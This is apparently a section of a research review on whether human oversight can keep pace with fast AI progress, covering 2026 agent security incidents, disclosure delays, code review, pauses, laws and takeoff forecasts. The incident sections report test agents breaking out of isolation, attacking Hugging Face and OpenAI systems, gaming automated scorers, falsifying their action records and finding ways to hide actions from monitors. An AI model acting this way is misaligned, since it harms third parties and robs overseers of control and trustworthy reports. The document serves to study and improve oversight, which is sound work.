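None of these experiments measures λ_S or β_S. To estimate λ_S, researchers would have to give the same oversight problem to teams of different sizes and see how much faster the larger ones improve. Wen and colleagues used teams of nine, and Chen and colleagues mostly used teams of five. The closest evidence comes from a run in which Chen's five agents could not read one another's results. They closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% when they could, which suggests that agents working in parallel build on one another's work, but each figure comes from a single run.

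Filling this gap in the evidence would be affordable. Wen and colleagues paid $22 an hour for each agent and its computing, so a team three times as large would cost about $53,000 for the same five days.

Measuring β_S is harder because it requires a scale with no upper limit. The PGR stops at 1 and compares one particular pair of models, so a score of 0.97 could represent very different achievements this year and next. A more useful unit might be the widest capability gap at which an overseer still succeeds 95% of the time. Researchers could track that gap across model generations using ratings like those of Engels and colleagues. Their present results show how oversight skill changes when the overseer is a more capable model, not how much research it takes to find a better oversight method.

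Chen and colleagues' point about slow feedback is a reason to expect a high β_S, because if each generation's faults take longer to appear, each improvement in oversight will need more work than the last. Cheap automated research is a reason to expect a fairly high λ_S, at least for faults that can be scored. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, or whether the difference between them exceeds the corresponding difference for capability.

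The equation also assumes that oversight, once gained, is never lost. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. If existing methods become less effective as capability grows, supervisors will need some of their new research just to make up for that loss, and favourable exponents would not be enough by themselves.

For problems without an automatic score, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that use finished research for comparison. One would give agents the notes and code from a completed project and compare how they continue it with what the original team did. In another, people without expertise would use agents to work on questions that scientists answered after the agents' training data ends. Only the organisers would know the right answers, so they could measure how often participants accept confident but mistaken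 research that they could not have done themselves.

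## How supervision has performed in practice

During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems they had no permission to use. Dates now available for some of these incidents show how long the developer took to notice and then to change something. The experiments on oversight methods did not measure these response times.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though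 nobody had told them to. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security tool's alert on 27 June to an improvised message board, but decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the service they were using for their messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

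Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had gained control of part of its internal systems. The company linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack. The company credits its own monitoring and investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts may be partly right. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that after an internal investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen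 credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

On either account, people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs seven weeks before anyone with the authority to stop the tests understood them. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved the software using what it learned from this incident. The method also depends on readable reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

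The nine days from the start of the attack to its discovery were a small part of the response time. If the problem arose with the first note on 12 May and the correction was in place on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training its most capable models without internet access, the response took 142 days. Capability that doubles every four months grows about 2.2-fold in that time.

Even 1 October may be too early an end date. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

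### From incident to disclosure

Three other cases took much longer to become known. One involved OpenAI's agents and the Australian government's Medicare portal. Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. Google confirmed its own incident in September. The last column of the table shows how much capability would grow between each incident and its disclosure if it doubled every four months.

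| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Others told | Delay | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1.06-fold |
| OpenAI agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 12 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic's first breach | April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | 1.7- to 2-fold |
| Google's incident | May | By about 19 September | About 19 September | 3.6 to 4.6 months | 1.9- to 2.2-fold |

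At today's pace, capability doubles about once during the longest of these delays, so the developer is still working with models fairly similar to the one that caused the trouble. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 12- to 25-fold during Google's delay.

These delays have different causes. OpenAI knew about the Medicare case for at least ten days before it told the Australian government, and better monitoring would not have shortened that delay. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The timing suggests that developers found many of the older incidents by searching their records once they knew what to look for. OpenAI's search was still producing results in October, and by then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised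 activity by its agents.

A later case went much faster. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI's rules after the July attack called for staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes of receiving a severe alert that the alarm was false.

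Going from weeks to minutes in two months is a large improvement, and it happened while capability was rising. But by September OpenAI was watching for this behaviour, so the May-to-July delay is a better guide to how long a developer takes to recognise a new kind of problem.

### Incidents that stay hidden

The public cases are a small and unrepresentative selection. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It had made 27 of these cases public when the state sued in November. Losing control does not necessarily mean that a successful attack followed. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a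 problem every major laboratory has found.

Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many agents ran and how closely people watched them. If reported incidents doubled, it could mean that models had become less reliable, that companies ran twice as many agents, or that they had started looking for incidents. The cases are also not independent. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside testing firm was involved in incidents at all three companies, so that firm's mistakes may explain several of the cases.

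The delays in the table are also biased downwards, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found. If a breach from June 2026 comes to light in 2028, it will raise the average considerably. Some breaches may never come to light. The agents in the July attack tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small test falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. It saw no sign of more serious tampering, but it might have missed tampering that was done well enough. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

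Most of the known cases also come from security tests in which developers had deliberately switched safeguards off. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the same kind of model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the risk to ordinary customers. They are more relevant to a short burst of AI progress, because a model that helps build its successor works inside the lab, often before the developer has added the safeguards meant for the public.

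### Investigators who needed AI

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, which the agents had produced in under a week. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

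The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a clearly malicious act without saying it was malicious.

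GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say that without AI, an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

In incidents of this size, agents already do more than people can read. People could still choose the questions, check samples and write the conclusions, so AI assistance shortened the response. But they had to trust their tools more than they wanted to, which made them less confident in the findings. The gap between what agents do and what people can read will widen if companies run more agents for longer, even if the agents don't become more capable.

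OpenAI also let the three examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, not the earlier warnings in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's planned corrections. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full independent investigation, which would trace the cause and check whether the corrections work, could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wants a law giving outsiders the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

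### Code review at twice the volume

Software engineers supervise AI every day by reviewing its code. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague decides whether to merge it into the shared program. If the change later causes problems, someone can revert it.

He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers whose output of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The share of pull requests that colleagues merged and the share later reverted both stayed flat. On an encouraging reading, supervision kept up, with reviewers handling twice as many changes without accepting a larger share of bad ones, perhaps because AI helped with the reviews or the code was easier to check.

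But the same figures would appear if reviewers had stopped looking closely. Suppose a team used to spend 50 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests, or 30 minutes on each. With 209 requests and the same 50 hours, each gets about 14 minutes. If the reviewers skim and approve whatever looks normal, the merge rate could stay the same. The revert rate counts only faults that someone has noticed and chosen to undo, so a security hole that nobody discovers for a year would not affect it. And a flat revert rate still means the number of reverted changes roughly doubled.

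Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by planting known faults in a random sample of pull requests and recording how many the reviewers catch as the volume grows. Without such an experiment, the findings rule out an obvious collapse in code review but not a gradual loss of attention.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

There is also good evidence that companies still stop when they find something wrong. After the July attack, OpenAI halted its research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and examined each kind of work before restarting it. In August it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted its external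 cybersecurity evaluations and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again after the incident of 20 September, this time for 11 days. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its own tests, the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. This is perhaps the best example of supervision working, since the company found the fault before any customer used the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the cancellation. At the four-month pace, that delay is a little under half a doubling.

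Since October, OpenAI has made some of its emergency measures routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also describes "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. According to Mills, in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the company has also named four outside organisations that will monitor its systems during testing before release.

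These pauses have been short, and most of them came after a failure that outsiders had seen or would soon see. They show that a developer can interrupt its work for a few weeks and still compete. It is much less certain whether a developer would stop for several months over a fault that only its own staff knew about, with a rival about to overtake it.

### Slowing down on purpose

Slower development has the same effect as a faster response. If capability doubled every seven months instead of every four, it would grow 1.6-fold during OpenAI's 142-day response instead of 2.2-fold. To limit growth to 1.6-fold with a four-month doubling time, OpenAI would have had to finish its response in 81 days.

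In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in September 2026. The other two need rivals to agree. In the July statement, company employees complained that nobody has the tools to coordinate this, and the lack of such tools remains the main practical obstacle.

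The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a much more ambitious plan in *AI 2040*. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and in the open, under a slowdown that each side could verify. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that outsiders can check their work.

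Even this slowdown would feel fast to most people. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Slower AI research would give people more time to supervise AI systems, but other institutions would still have to adapt at an unprecedented speed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). If each company holds back its own unsafe models, a general slowdown would mostly delay the safe ones. President Trump was blunter, promising never to "stifle" AI and saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to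 CBS News and the Associated Press in September. Semafor reports that people who favour faster development also reject the AI Futures plan's premise that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity.

Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and a slowdown would give up some of that gain. A slowdown could also create an overhang, in which companies keep buying chips while they limit training, and the first to abandon the limits could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A lasting agreement would therefore probably have to cover computing hardware too.

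Zuckerberg's argument fits the events of the autumn fairly well, since several companies held back models or training without a common rule. But it works only for faults that a company has already found, and several of this year's faults took developers months to find. A general slowdown also gives developers time to look for faults they haven't found. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that governments may not adopt their plan, given the deadlock in Congress and the rivalry between the United States and China.

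### How long laws take

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August and told the Australian government in September. A similar duty to inform victims would have shortened that delay, but not the weeks before it, when OpenAI did not yet know about the case.

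Illinois will require audits from 2028, at least 17 months after the Hugging Face attack. Capability that doubles every four months grows about 20-fold in that time. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, were postponed and will start in December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). At the same doubling rate, capability would grow about a thousandfold over those 40 months. The duties also mostly concern how organisations use AI, and would do little about an agent that escapes from a test inside a laboratory.

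Older laws can apply sooner than new ones. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack under the state's existing public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and is asking the court to order both changes and penalties. A judgment could take years, but an investigation can reveal facts earlier, as this one did when it revealed the count of more than 80 incidents.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of the benefits and risks emerges, because a legislature could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. Governments would then have done most of the lawmaking before they had to respond. They would also need to see the evidence promptly, but Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure.

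## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability, which is of little help in judging whether progress will be gradual or come in a short burst. Two people may both expect AI to match human experts in 2040, even if one expects fourteen years of steady progress and the other expects thirteen slow years followed by a year of very rapid progress. Only forecasts of speed address the question directly, and they are much rarer.

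### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026. The institute counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

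The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it comes at all. They put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. They also gave a conditional 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall, so the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. It had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

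The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, although a machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and staff at leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

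Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, had much earlier dates in July 2026. The median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These are earlier than the dates in the other two surveys partly because Metaculus's definitions are easier to meet. None of these dates shows whether the forecasters expect a burst.

### Forecasts of speed

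The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace from before 2024. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast. Other accounts put the model's horizon nearer 4 hours.

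The same experts gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so their median implies a doubling time of at least a year and a half. At the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, it would take about ten months. The experts were in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown rather than compression. The superforecasters' median was 2028. After an earlier forecasting round about AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

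Surveys that ask directly about acceleration have been small. METR's pilot with the institute (2025) had 18 participants, 8 of them specialists in forecasting AI.

The most detailed evidence on what researchers think comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or nonprofits.

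Field and his co-authors do not report what share of participants expected an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited compute. The definition participants heard also set no time limit, so someone could accept it whether they expected the process to take six months or twenty years.

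Seventeen participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. This concern bears more directly on the question of supervision than anything in the larger surveys, though it is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI.

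The participants offered several explanations for the divide. They said company staff see unpublished results, remember sceptical arguments that later failed, and often joined because they already believed in rapid progress. The companies also need to impress investors. In universities, criticism earns respect and talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. The number of people on each side therefore doesn't show who is right, and the 25 participants, whom the interviewers selected partly through personal contacts, are not a representative sample.

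Anthropic's staff also expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 26% thought that AI capable of recursive self-improvement with little human intervention already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. Yet Anthropic had rated none of its research as free of human involvement, and OpenAI said that people still chose its research priorities. Many of that 26% probably had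 a weaker kind of self-improvement in mind.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a short burst of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates all its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median.

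In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted for 2025. For instance, the group had predicted that models would score 85% on a benchmark of software repairs by mid-2025, but actual scores rose more slowly. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

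The 65% depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group weighted each category equally to keep compute from dominating. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group also graded its own predictions. Most importantly, the grades cover only 2025, and the scenario's takeoff does not begin until 2027, so they are not evidence of whether automated research would produce a takeoff.

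The group's forecasts have since moved a long way, in both directions:

| Published | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff most likely in 2027, though his median was not 2027 |
| December 2025 | Even chance of fully automated coding by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Even chance of fully automated coding by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
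| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The group counts coding as automated when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It says a "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In April 2026, it moved them earlier because time horizons had grown faster than expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The forecasts changed only slightly in August, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

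After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. On this measure, events were now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

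They reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations, such as extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, which gave a median date of February 2027. Requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May gave a later date.

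The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's report about Anthropic. If much of the company's acceleration came from extra compute or from catching up with competitors, those methods would all be wrong. The filtered model is especially vulnerable to this error because it discards more than 96% of the futures its authors thought possible in August and keeps those in which AI's help was unusually strong.

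Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though some moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that many should have changed their minds months earlier based on the companies' own statements. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timescale an outlier even among the people who fear AI most.

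Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. He calculates that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. The AI Futures update relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so both could be right about the company they studied.

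### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under the usual time limits. Christiano recorded the terms on LessWrong in February 2022. Yudkowsky put the probability of a gold medal above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. Christiano gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

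AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. It solved all but the last of the six problems, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules. Yudkowsky therefore won on the medal, and Christiano was right about the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky had given the medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one on this kind of question. Both had thought the medal unlikely, as had the forecasters in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters in that tournament gave gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

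The result is weak evidence about takeoff, because AI can become good at mathematics faster than people expect without having helped to design itself. Progress also wasn't abrupt. An earlier DeepMind system had come within a point of gold in 2024, though it needed far longer than the contest allows. This fits Christiano's general argument that a slightly worse version comes first, but it came only a year before.

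### Too slow on tests, too fast on work

The Olympiad and time-horizon forecasts were too cautious, and so was an influential model of AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She assumed that better algorithms would make software about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes software about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

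Forecasts about jobs and everyday use have often been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymously written site, had scored five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as failures. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected agents to join the workforce that year. Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, but even at Anthropic the share passed 80% only in 2026. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate of four in five is not representative of AI forecasts in general.

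The Metaculus forecast for when weakly general AI will arrive has also moved later, even though scores on most benchmarks have risen. Part of the shift may be due to the question's criteria, which require a single system to pass several specific tests, including a form of the Turing test. Developers have little reason to arrange all of these tests.

These errors suggest that forecasts should have benchmark scores rising somewhat faster and practical effects arriving somewhat later. They don't show how to correct forecasts of a self-sustaining acceleration, because nobody has yet seen one happen or clearly fail to happen. The AI Futures Project's August estimate is one of the few forecasts of AI's effect on the speed of progress that anyone has been able to check. It looks far too low, but only if METR's estimate for a single company is right.

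In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubts that anyone else knows it either. He writes that with far more AI researchers than compute to run their experiments, progress could stall or accelerate sharply.

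## Observations that would tell the two trajectories apart

### Christiano's criterion

Anyone with economic statistics could use Christiano's definition to test the speed of a takeoff. The takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Growth figures may distinguish the two trajectories too late for anyone to act on them. Suppose world output grows by 3% in one year and then by 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 100% in the following years. By Christiano's criterion this is a slow takeoff, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months into the year of 60% growth, about 22 months before the first one-year doubling ends. But by then the economy has had a year of 35% growth, more than ten times the usual rate, and statisticians need months more to publish the figures.

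A burst of AI progress could also end before output responds. In the growth models' fast case, AI software doubles in quality nine times in 17 months, much less than the four years the test needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new methods to take decades to spread through the economy. If they are right, output might not double in a year even after AI research had become much too fast for people to supervise. The criterion is useful for settling the argument afterwards, but a warning would have to come from measurements closer to the research.

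### How many improvements it takes to notice

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. If progress is steady, the average wait for the next improvement stays the same. If progress is accelerating, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next one by a fixed percentage. The observer records a set number of waits and then decides once, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either direction.

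A few short waits between improvements are weak evidence of acceleration, because random waits vary widely. Even under steady progress, 39% of them are less than half the average. The evidence gets stronger with each improvement, because an accelerating process moves further from a steady one.

The number of observations needed depends on the size of the improvements. These figures use the fast case, in which *r* is about 1.39 and software quality initially doubles at a rate of once every 4.5 months:

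| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Time left in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

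"Time left" is the time until the equation reaches infinity. With 1% steps, the observer can decide when progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, compared with more than 11 times with doublings. Smaller steps help because halving the step size roughly doubles the number of improvements that arrive each month, but raises the number needed to decide by a factor of only about 1.6.

A real observer would do worse than the ideal one, who knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement as it happens, and knows that any acceleration began at the start of the record. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who lacked only the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations guarantees a reliable answer. Checking after every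 improvement for an acceleration that begins at an unknown time requires a different test, which Li and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The model also leaves out shortages of compute and data, and nobody knows how large real improvements are. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and the timelines it gives in months are not forecasts.

Even counting the improvements would be hard. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. By the next day, three had been withdrawn over a sign error, leaving 719. An observer would have to choose among these numbers, and none of them is a count of independent breakthroughs.

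Companies can log small improvements, but outsiders mostly see finished models that combine many of them. No analysis of the finished models alone can do better than the best analysis of a company's full record, so the company could recognise an acceleration well before anyone else. The difference is probably smaller than the one between the table's first and third rows, because models that combine many small improvements arrive more regularly than single large breakthroughs.

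### When a response has to start

For improvements that each double capability, Li and colleagues find a 95% probability that the time left is at least 2.148 times the current expected doubling time. A response that takes 12 months and must be ready with 95% probability therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least

12 / 2.148 ≈ 5.6 months

The fast case begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Even if it started on the first day, a 12-month response would be ready in only 86% of cases, short of the 95% standard. The longest response that meets the standard from that starting point takes 9.7 months. OpenAI took 142 days to respond after its agents' first warning signs, and a response of that length could start as late as when the doubling time reaches about 2.2 months.

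Someone who waits for the detection test's result before starting a 12-month response will almost certainly not finish in time, whether progress comes in 1% steps or in doublings. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. For instance, a government could decide now to begin a particular response if the doubling time falls below six months, without first proving that the doubling time will keep falling.

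Such a rule can produce false alarms. If *r* is below 1, a doubling time of 4.5 months will lengthen on its own, and the government will have prepared for a burst that doesn't happen.

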